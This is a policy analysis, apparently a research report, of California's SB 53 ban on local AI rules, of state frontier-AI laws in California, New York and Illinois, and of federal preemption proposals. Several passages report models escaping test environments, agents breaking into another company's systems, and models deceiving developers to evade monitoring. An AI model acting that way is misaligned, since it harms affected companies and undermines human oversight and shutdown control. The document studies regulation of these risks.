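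The politics changed after the session ended. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft AI safety rules and revived the "kill switch" idea from the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). Two months later his administration published its recommendations, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes:

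- the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards;
- independent testers should check models throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies should have verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state should be able to order a shutdown in an emergency;
- the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

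Section 5(f) would stop a city from imposing almost any of this on frontier developers.

Legislators introduced the first bills on December 7, the opening day of the new session. The package includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta is co-sponsoring one of the bills, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power among research, reducing risk and serving customers. It would also cap the computing power they use to build more capable systems and give the Office of Emergency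 Services a role in setting the pace.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra seems likely to sign some stronger requirements, though it's hard to tell how far they would go. In September, as a candidate, he would not commit to Newsom's guidelines, according to LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). By November he called Newsom's report a starting point and promised "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", as Wolffe reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026). His promise covers most of the report's list but omits a cap on self-improvement.

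An ordinary bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. Newsom would prefer a special session, and a short one could save several months, because under the state constitution a law from a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. Wolffe describes the special session as a way for the new laws to take effect immediately, but that would require an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote, which the Legislature can also use in a regular session. Becerra would probably have to call the special session, since he takes office in early January.

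Some legislators doubt that statutes can keep up with AI development. In September, Bores, Gounardes and Didech, who sponsored the New York and Illinois frontier laws, asked the frontier labs to agree among themselves on a pace of development that outsiders could verify (*Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). They suggested that such an agreement might arrive sooner than legislation, but did not offer it as a replacement.

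Leaving federal preemption aside, California seems more likely than not to enact a materially stronger law by the end of 2027. The outgoing governor, his successor and the Attorney General all say they want one. The main reason for caution is that the Legislature heavily weakened SB 53 in the two weeks before passing it.

No city is known to have regulated frontier models before the state acted. Newsom's office instead explains the state's action by pointing to dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. This is one case, but it suggests that the state can act without local rules being passed first.

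### What state agencies can do on their own

A state agency can regulate private companies only if a statute gives it the power, and SB 53 gives very little.

Since the September 2025 amendments, the Attorney General can't update the definition of who must comply, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what it must consider, including whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. Even if the Legislature adopted every recommendation, only the set of developers who must comply would change, and the law's requirements would stay the same.

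The Office of Emergency Services can accept an equivalent federal reporting standard, but it can't add questions about safeguards, require a test or delay a release. Becker's bill would change that more than any other proposal so far, by letting the office influence how fast companies build instead of only collecting reports.

New York's frontier law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with broad power to make rules. These can include "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). If officials there find the developers' risk summaries too vague, they can probably demand better ones without a new statute, while California's officials would have to go back to the Legislature.

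Agencies with power under other laws can sometimes regulate frontier developers indirectly. For example, the California Privacy Protection Agency requires many large businesses to have yearly audits of how they secure personal information. These audits may reveal weak computer security at an AI company, but they don't cover whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

A governor's executive order binds state agencies, not private companies. Newsom's planned December order would let agencies prepare for laws that haven't yet passed, but it could do little more than that. The governor can also tell state departments which AI products to buy, and the state is a much bigger customer than any city. In a declared emergency, state law gives the governor very broad police powers. A governor might try to use them against an out-of-control model, but no one has tested this in court,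 and the administration's request for explicit shutdown authority suggests that it doesn't want to rely on emergency powers.

SB 813 does not provide stronger state requirements. A California agency can't enforce a general standard on companies unless a statute gives it that power and it adopts the standard through formal rulemaking. The Chamber of Commerce raised this problem in July when it asked whether SB 813's standards would be guidance or requirements. A statute can later make voluntary standards binding by referring to them, which may be their main use.

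### A ballot initiative

Voters can bypass the Legislature, the governor and Section 5(f) altogether, because a statewide initiative is state law.

Any California voter can propose a ballot initiative by filing the text with the Attorney General and paying a $2,000 fee. After a public comment period and a fiscal review, the proponents have 180 days to collect signatures. An initiative statute needs signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a constitutional amendment needs 8 percent. Based on the 2022 vote, those thresholds were 546,651 and 874,641 signatures. The November 2026 vote will determine the thresholds for new measures. The next regular ballot for an initiative is in November 2028, so passing a statute through the Legislature would probably be faster.

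An initiative can do nearly everything a statute can, as long as it covers only one subject. It could require audits, or repeal Section 5(f) and let cities regulate these risks again. It could also create a regulator, as voters did for privacy in 2020 with Proposition 24, which set up the California Privacy Protection Agency and gave it money and rule-making power.

The Legislature can't amend or repeal an initiative statute without another public vote, unless the initiative allows it. That protects a strong law from later weakening, but it is risky for a subject that changes as fast as AI. If voters had written SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations into an initiative with no amendment clause, changing it would take another statewide campaign. Proposition 24 handled this fairly well by letting a simple majority of the Legislature pass amendments that further its purposes.

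Industry can use ballot initiatives too. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent over $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted their drivers from a state employment law. The Legislature can amend most of its terms only by a seven-eighths vote. AI companies could sponsor a modest safety initiative that the Legislature would find almost impossible to strengthen. They have enough money to do this and to fight someone else's measure.

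OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed rival 2026 ballot initiatives on children's use of chatbots, then agreed in January 2026 to combine them. In its fiscal review of another proposed AI initiative, the Legislative Analyst's Office described SB 53's duties as focused largely on public reporting. It is unclear whether anyone has filed a measure on catastrophic risk for 2028.

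An initiative is often most useful as a threat that pushes the Legislature to pass a bill. Since 2014, proponents have been able to withdraw a measure before it qualifies for the ballot, which gives them until late June 2028 to make a deal for that year's election. A well-funded AI safety campaign could therefore get a statute without reaching the ballot, as the financial privacy coalition did in 2003 and the soda industry did in 2018. A city can't easily replace its preempted ordinance this way, because collecting the signatures usually costs millions of dollars. State law also bars cities from spending public money to campaign for a measure.

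### Negligence claims and the Attorney General

People harmed by a frontier model can sue the developer for negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their injury. SB 53 has little effect on these suits. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't make developers liable for harm from their models, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes Wiener's summary: "No liability." But Section 5(c) leaves ordinary negligence law in place. A separate 2025 law, AB 316, prevents developers from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

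SB 53 may help plaintiffs indirectly, because it makes large developers publish the precautions they plan to take. If a company skipped a test that its own framework required and a disaster followed, a jury would probably hear about the skipped test. Starting in 2028, Illinois's audit reports could supply similar evidence.

The local ban also affects private lawsuits. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute, ordinance or regulation designed to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. A city audit ordinance could therefore have set a standard for private lawsuits as well as for the city's own enforcement. Because SB 53 voids such ordinances, plaintiffs have to rely on its reporting duties, and it is much harder to argue that a late report caused an injury than that a missing safeguard did.

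Negligence law has serious gaps as a way of preventing catastrophes. Courts generally award damages only after the harm, and a terrorist's misuse of a model may weaken the causal link to the developer. Many victims couldn't recover at all, since in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) the state Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover purely financial losses from the huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer is worth, so the threat of damages would not fully reflect the risk. Lawsuits still give companies some reason to be careful, though probably more for small, frequent harms than for the rare, enormous ones in SB 53.

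The Attorney General can act earlier by enforcing SB 53, but no suit under the act appears to be public yet. His November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies prominently on older laws.

The definitions in SB 53 may explain part of that. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", but under the enacted text, a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack with no injuries would have to do more than $1 billion in damage to count as the catastrophe the act describes. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of AI agents could therefore break into another company's systems, as the state alleges happened in July, and the developer might not have to report it under SB 53. The July attack might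 fit the deception category, but a plaintiff with an easier claim has little reason to argue that it does.

The suit could still produce stronger requirements for OpenAI. A judge could order the company to change how it contains its agents, or the company could agree to outside audits in a settlement. Neither outcome would bind other developers, though they would know what to expect if their own agents escaped.

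The first official figures on how SB 53 works are due by January 1, 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report on the whistleblower complaints he has received, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Both reports will be anonymized, so they may show how often developers report incidents without identifying them.

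### What Illinois and New York chose

Illinois is the best evidence that a state can bar local rules and still require more of developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's frontier AI law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The law copies most of SB 53 and adds a requirement for a yearly independent audit, which California had dropped.

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act, assesses its internal controls, and explains any departures. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted report with a summary and send it to the state. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't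 depend on the result (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

This audit requirement is stricter than California's law but still fairly mild. The auditor checks whether the company does what it promised, and the company mostly decides what to promise. A developer with a vague framework could pass, though the auditor's public report might make the vagueness embarrassing.

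The local ban in Illinois's SB 315 is shorter than California's and probably broader, since it doesn't seem to be limited to catastrophic risk. It declares the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", a phrase that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) traces to Article VII, section 6(h) of the Illinois Constitution. Illinois gives its larger cities wide home-rule powers, but section 6(h) lets the legislature take a power away from them by specifically claiming it for the state. Chicago therefore couldn't make the argument about municipal affairs that a California charter city could. One passage of the law firm's summary says the clause covers all AI regulation, but its more detailed account and Morrison Foerster's both refer to frontier models, which is the safer reading.

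New York's original RAISE Act required yearly audits and forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendments removed both requirements, according to Cooley, and brought the law much closer to SB 53. The amended act does not mention local rules.

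| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rules | Bans recent ones on frontier developers' catastrophic risk | Silent | Reserves regulation of frontier models to the state |
| Independent audit | None; removed before passage | None; removed by amendment | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
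| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits and frameworks from 2028 |

New York City therefore has a possible route to its own rules that San Francisco and Chicago don't have. Under New York's constitution and its Municipal Home Rule Law, a city can regulate for the safety of its residents unless its law conflicts with a state law or enters a field that the state has taken over. New York courts, like California's, can find that the state has taken over a field even if the state's law doesn't say so, and a court could rule either way here. A developer would argue that a dedicated state office, with mandatory filings, fees and broad rule-making power, leaves no room for a city regulator. The city would answer that the legislature knew about California's express ban, copied much of the rest of California's law and left the ban out.

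The city doesn't seem to have used this opening, but it already requires a different kind of AI audit. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, employers that use automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit and publish the results. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, they found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, and the law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether they do. Still, the result suggests that a city audit rule may not work without substantial enforcement. A frontier rule would be easier to enforce in one respect, because it would apply to a handful of well-known companies.

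Illinois has both a local ban and an audit requirement, but that doesn't show that a ban is harmless or that it helps a stronger law to pass. California has a ban without audits, and New York has neither. Legislators can therefore pass a ban with or without audits, but three states are too few to measure an effect. Illinois also acted last, with two laws to copy and with OpenAI and Anthropic publicly in favor of its bill. By June 2026, Anthropic had moved from supporting SB 53's transparency rules to calling for mandatory outside testing. Most importantly, no city in any of these states is known to have had a frontier model rule for a ban to remove, so the comparison can't show what state legislators would have done if one had.

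### How one state's rule can reach the others

Californians will benefit from Illinois's audits even if California never requires its own. A frontier developer normally has one safety team, one set of internal controls and one framework for the whole company, so the auditor that Illinois requires will have to examine those. Once the company publishes the audit report, California's Attorney General can read it. If the company fixes a weakness in a model before release, users everywhere get the fix.

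This is why Davis Wright Tremaine claims that the three state laws already amount to a de facto national standard. Levi and colleagues call them an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair. The core duties are nearly identical, so one compliance program can cover most of them, but the deadlines, filings and audits differ. A developer can usually handle these differences by following the strictest version, such as by reporting every incident within 72 hours, unless two states have incompatible requirements.

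The local ban matters less for audits if SB 315 survives, because a San Francisco ordinance requiring a yearly compliance audit would mostly duplicate one that the same companies must have from 2028. Without the ban, the city might have gained audits about a year earlier, or stricter audits that tested the safeguards themselves.

The simplest limit on the mechanism is that some rules apply to a product rather than a company, so a developer can avoid them by turning off a feature or delaying a release in one state. In 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which could process both images and text, from the European Union because of uncertainty about regulation. Illinois has less than 4 percent of the US population, so a company might well leave rather than accept a very costly rule, such as a cap on computing power. Leaving California would be much harder for companies with their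 headquarters and much of their staff there, so probably only California, the federal government or a group of large states could impose a rule that costly.

The RAISE Act may also leave out some models that a company uses only internally. It applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. An experimental model that a company builds and runs only in its California offices and in data centers outside New York may therefore be exempt. California's suit against OpenAI is about agents running on experimental models, so the question matters in practice. California's own law may be the only state law that clearly applies to such models.

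California also has limited power to regulate conduct outside the state, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether it covers such conduct. Morrison Foerster thinks it may, while Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply beyond the state's borders. The question hardly matters for OpenAI or Anthropic, which make their main decisions in San Francisco, but it matters more for a developer based in another state that only has users in California. A bill like Becker's would be safer if it specified which connection to California triggers the cap.

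The US Constitution also restricts state laws that discriminate against or heavily burden interstate commerce. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though almost all affected farms were in other states. Under that decision, an audit rule that treats companies from every state alike would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. A rule on where and how much a company may train AI models would be harder to defend because it would not be tied to a sale in California.

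State rules work least well on developers with no office, staff or assets in the United States. Once a foreign company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them. A state has few practical ways to make that company hire an auditor or pay a penalty, and a city would have even fewer.

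## How federal preemption changes the effect of the ban

Congress could block most ways of adopting stronger state rules, and members of both parties have written bills that would do so. The effect of the local ban depends on how much state and local regulation a federal law would allow. If Congress barred both California and its cities from regulating frontier models, Section 5(f) would have no additional effect on the cities. If Congress left the subject to the states, or set a minimum standard that states could exceed, Section 5(f) would be the main obstacle to a San Francisco ordinance.

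### The 2025 moratorium and the defense bill

The House passed the first and broadest proposal on May 22, 2025, as section 43201(c) of a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred every "State or political subdivision", which includes cities, counties and other local bodies, from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or otherwise regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The main exceptions were for laws that made AI easier to use and general laws that treated AI like anything else. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) says the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

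Senate supporters tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, then offered to shorten it to five years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Hung calls the vote a clear rejection but thinks the debate also revealed lasting pressure to centralize AI policy.

That pressure returned in November 2025, when House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly military policy bill that Congress almost always passes (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025). President Trump publicly backed the idea the next day. But on December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State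 AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). Congress passed the bill without preemption.

### The executive order of December 11, 2025

Acting alone, Trump then issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in BEAD, a federal program that extends internet access, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify those laws. It directed White House aides to draft a preemption bill that would exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state purchasing.

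The executive order can't cancel SB 53 because the Supremacy Clause covers only the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. A president can override a state law only by using a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice, but Texas refused. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the US Supreme Court sided with Texas because no federal law made the ruling binding on the state. Federal agencies' rules can likewise displace state law only within the authority that Congress gave the agencies.

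The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates some other federal law or the Constitution. It could argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce, but that would be difficult after the Supreme Court upheld California's pork law. A free speech claim looks more promising. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and similar content. SB 53 also makes companies publish their policies, although a description of safety tests is closer to ordinary product information than an opinion on hate speech is.

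The federal government could also cite foreign policy as a reason for preemption. The White House's March 2026 framework for legislation calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with foreign policy implications, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies because it interfered with the president's diplomacy. But in that case the president had made formal agreements with foreign governments on the same subject, and no comparable agreements seem to exist for frontier AI disclosures.

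The order has produced little law so far. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced it with a weaker law on May 14, 2026, before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which laws like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission lacks that authority. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

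It is unclear whether the Justice Department has considered suing over SB 53. In late November, Broadband Breakfast reviewed a year of federal actions, and the only Justice Department litigation it mentioned was against Colorado.

The order has still affected state politics. MultiState reports that the threat to broadband funds was one reason Virginia lawmakers held back on AI bills. Colorado similarly retreated under pressure from two lawsuits, though legislators there had other reasons to rewrite an unpopular law.

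### Section 121 of the Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft was the first serious attempt to trade preemption for federal safety rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) thought any preemption law would need a bipartisan compromise like this, even with Republicans controlling Congress and the White House.

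Section 121 would bar state and local governments for three years from passing or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model," including laws they already have. The draft's definition of development, as reproduced by Bullock, covers what a developer does before deployment, including setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, evaluating it, and deciding whether it is safe or capable enough to release. The draft exempts generally applicable laws, laws on activities after deployment such as the offering and use of AI products, and any authority the draft gives to states.

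The word "specifically" limits section 121 much as it limits Section 5(f), but no existing federal preemption law contains the phrase "specifically regulating", so the phrase's scope is uncertain. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does in practice rather than what it mentions. He cites National Meat Association v. Harris (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that California couldn't get around a federal ban on state slaughterhouse rules by prohibiting the sale of the meat instead. Under that approach, a San Francisco ordinance against *offering* an unaudited model would also be preempted, because a developer could comply only by changing what it does before release.

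In exchange, Congress would impose federal duties:

- Large frontier developers would publish safety frameworks, and frontier developers would publish transparency reports, both closely based on the state laws.
- Frontier developers would report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk.
- Large frontier developers would hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" within a year, and again every six months, to assess whether their safeguards were adequate.
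- Violations would cost up to $1 million each, with every day counting separately.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, would run the system with $100 million a year and could write detailed rules. Bullock considers that rule-making power the main improvement on state law. He points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. A federal regulator could set a minimum standard for frameworks. But he concludes that the draft as written would do more harm than good, because section 121 would also block stronger laws that state legislatures might otherwise pass through 2029.

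Industry, labor and civil society groups all objected to the bargain, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act and the midterms

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and no action beyond referral to committee.

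Its preemption clause, section 9, drops the three-year limit and the broad term "development". It would bar any "State or political subdivision" from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the intended targets.

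The word "new" could be read in two ways that would help California. SB 53 would survive if "new" means imposed after the federal law, since its duties took effect in January 2026. If the word instead means going beyond the federal obligations, much of SB 53 could survive because it duplicates them. The sponsors' summary supports neither reading, and a court that consulted it would probably hold that section 9 displaces SB 53's disclosure and reporting duties. But courts give the text priority over a sponsor's summary, so California would have a real argument that those duties survive.

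The federal duties would be stronger than SB 53's. The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would require yearly compliance audits of large frontier developers, and continuing assessments of the very largest by a licensed verifier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. State attorneys general, but not city attorneys, could opt in to receive incident reports and sue for penalties.

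By September, Senate negotiators were considering overriding state AI laws, imposing a duty of care on AI companies, and giving the federal government power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing a Reuters report).

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. Hashim (2026) wrote the next morning in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Even with 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump also keeps his veto. Hashim expects a bill with stricter safety standards and narrower preemption than the FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it.

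On November 19, Trahan published an outline calling for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal bill and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan 2026), she argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to act.

Congress had passed no AI preemption law by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone is trying to attach one to a year-end bill. Republicans control both chambers until the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The FRONTIER Act expires that day unless it has become law. To pass a preemption law before then, Republicans would need several Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats have little reason to provide them a few weeks before taking over. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep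 differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

### Four cases, with and without the local ban

Suppose again that San Francisco wants to regulate how OpenAI and Anthropic manage catastrophic risk. Its options depend on both Congress and Section 5(f).

| Federal law | City's power without the local ban | City's power with the local ban | What the ban removes |
|---|---|---|---|
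| None | Audits, tests and shutdown plans, subject to the ordinary rules on conflict with state law | Purchasing, taxes, lawsuits and general rules only | Nearly all direct power over these risks |
| A minimum that allows stricter rules | Anything stricter than the minimum that doesn't conflict with state law | Same as with no federal law | The power to exceed the minimum |
| Three-year freeze on development rules | Some rules on released models, then full power after three years | Neither | A little at first, much more later |
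| Broad moratorium | General laws and laws that make AI easier to use | The same | Almost nothing while it lasts |

**With no federal law**, Section 5(f) has its full effect. The estimated 4 percent chance that the ban prevents a stronger state law assumes this case because it is the situation today. Any chance that Congress will block the states anyway makes the ban's expected harm somewhat smaller.

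**A federal minimum** that didn't displace stricter laws would not by itself lift California's restriction on its own cities. The closest precedent is *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004). Missouri had barred its cities from selling telecommunications services, and the cities cited a federal law that stopped states from excluding "any entity" from that market. The Supreme Court held that such general wording didn't free cities from their own state's restrictions, and that Congress would have had to make that intent much clearer.

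A federal bill could override California's ban on local rules by providing, for example, that a political subdivision may adopt stricter rules "notwithstanding any state law". Trahan's outline, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, refers to state laws and has no such provision. Congress might also hesitate for constitutional reasons, since ordering a state to let its cities regulate would intrude on how the state organizes its own government.

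Without Section 5(f), the city could probably set rules stricter than the bill's minimum, even if the bill mentioned only "State" laws. Congress once barred state and local rules on trucking but preserved "the safety regulatory authority of a State". In City of Columbus v. Ours Garage (2002), the Supreme Court let Columbus, Ohio, keep its tow-truck safety rules because a state can normally delegate its authority to its cities. California's constitution delegates such authority to cities, but Section 5(f) withdraws it for catastrophic-risk rules on frontier AI developers.

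With a federal minimum, someone would also have to decide whether a rule is "more protective". An audit ordinance might require tougher testing than the federal standard but set a later deadline. Courts would have to decide one rule at a time unless Congress gave the decision to an agency.

Under the three-year freeze, a local audit of how a company trains and tests its models would be unlawful with or without California's ban. The ban would matter mostly for rules on released models. Without it, San Francisco might require a developer to report dangerous misuse of a model already on sale. The freeze's exception for post-deployment activities could protect that rule, but California's ban, Section 5(f), applies both before and after release.

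The difference would grow when the freeze ended. SB 53's duties should then become enforceable again, because federal preemption suspends a state law without repealing it. Section 5(f), which has no expiry date, would still apply to San Francisco.

A broad federal moratorium would make SB 53's ban almost irrelevant. The 2025 text would have blocked an audit ordinance and most of the substitutes cities have now, such as AI-specific chatbot rules for minors. It would also have blocked taxes and fees aimed at AI systems. A city attorney could still have brought an ordinary fraud or nuisance case under a general law.

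After the midterms, the first two cases are the most likely, and the ban has the most effect in them. As a rough guess, there is a little over an even chance that Congress passes no preemption law by the end of 2027, and perhaps a one in three chance that it passes a minimum that allows stricter rules. Most of the remaining probability is for a law that caps what states can do on a few subjects. A moratorium like the one in 2025 now seems very unlikely. If Republicans had kept Congress, federal preemption might soon have made Section 5(f) irrelevant.

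### The FRONTIER Act as a mixture

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, doesn't exactly match any of the four cases, because section 9 only partly overlaps with Section 5(f). An ordinance requiring audits of frontier developers would violate both. A city rule requiring developers to be able to shut a model down would violate Section 5(f) but probably not section 9, which covers disclosure, auditing and reporting but does not mention safeguards themselves. The city still couldn't require an outsider to check that the shutdown system worked, since that would be an audit.

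Under the same reading, California could adopt some of the requirements Newsom has proposed, including shutdown plans and a cap on self-improving AI. A developer would argue that the federal power to suspend dangerous models rules out a similar state power. The bill makes that power exclusive only among federal officials, which supports the state's position, but a court could still find that a particular state order conflicted with a federal one.

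Section 9 is broader than the local ban in that it protects every company that builds an AI model, even one too small to have any federal duties under the bill. Section 5(f) does not cover a San Francisco audit rule for firms that have never trained a model above 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act would block that rule if the audit concerned catastrophic risk, leaving those firms with no audit requirement from any level of government.

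The bill may not protect a city's authority over its own AI purchases. Section 9 preserves the authority of states and political subdivisions to govern the purchase and use of AI "by State governments". San Francisco could cite the tow-truck case to argue that "State governments" includes cities. A developer would answer that Congress mentioned political subdivisions a few lines earlier but left them out of this phrase. The city could also argue that a buyer choosing a product imposes no obligation on anyone. A drafter could avoid the dispute by adding "or local" before "governments".

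### Whether cities would be a refuge

Even without SB 53's local ban, cities probably could not keep regulating if Congress blocked the states, because the federal bills cover local governments too. The 2025 moratorium and the FRONTIER Act both apply to any "State or political subdivision", and eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* describes section 121 of the June draft as covering state or local laws.

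A federal preemption bill that didn't mention cities would still do little to protect their AI rules. In Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Laboratories (1985), the Supreme Court said that it analyzes local ordinances in the same way as statewide laws when deciding whether federal law preempts them. If a federal court struck down a California AI rule for burdening interstate commerce, San Francisco couldn't impose the same rule.

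Cities could pass some rules that states avoid because of federal pressure that falls short of law. The executive order works partly by threatening a state's broadband money, and legislators who fear losing it may drop a bill. A city council has less direct responsibility for that money and might go ahead with its own rule. But the federal government could treat a state as "onerous" because of its cities' rules, which would give the state a strong reason to stop them. California also doesn't seem to need cities' help, because Newsom and his successor have both called for stronger rules since the order.

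Some local rules might also survive under the federal bills' exceptions. Both Obernolte-Trahan bills preserve general laws and many rules on how people use AI, so cities could still regulate in those areas. Section 5(f) allows most of these local rules too. The ban blocks a rule that federal law would allow only if the rule targets catastrophic risk from frontier developers, as the shutdown rule does under the FRONTIER Act.

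### If SB 53's duties fell and the ban survived

A federal law or court ruling might stop California from enforcing SB 53's transparency and reporting rules while Section 5(f) remained in force. State law would then bar cities from regulating a risk that the state no longer regulated.

The text suggests that the ban would survive, because under Section 5(e) SB 53 yields only to the extent that federal law preempts it. The FRONTIER Act would displace state requirements that impose obligations on AI developers, and section 121 would displace laws that regulate the development of models. The ban, in Section 5(f), does neither because it restricts only local governments, so these provisions would not displace it.

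The severability clause in Section 5(a) also favors the survival of Section 5(f). California courts usually give effect to such a clause if the remaining provision is grammatically complete without the invalid one, can operate without it, and would have been adopted by the Legislature without it. Section 5(f) easily meets the first two conditions because it is a complete sentence and a judge can apply it without enforcing any developer's duties. The definitions of "frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk" would still be in the code even if the duties around them were unenforceable.

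A city's best argument would be about the third condition. SB 53 created a statewide system and removed local rules that might have competed with it. Without that system, there seems to be no reason to remove the local rules, and it is hard to believe that the Legislature would have passed a bill whose only effect was to stop cities from addressing catastrophic risk. The city could add that Section 5(f) begins "This act preempts", which suggests that the act as a whole was meant to replace local law.

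A California precedent makes that argument less promising. In 2011 the Legislature passed a law dissolving the state's redevelopment agencies, which cities used to finance local building projects, and a companion law letting agencies survive if they made payments to schools and other services. In California Redevelopment Association v. Matosantos (2011), the state Supreme Court struck down the companion law. It upheld the dissolution law, relying partly on a severability clause, so the agencies closed even though the Legislature had given them a way to survive.

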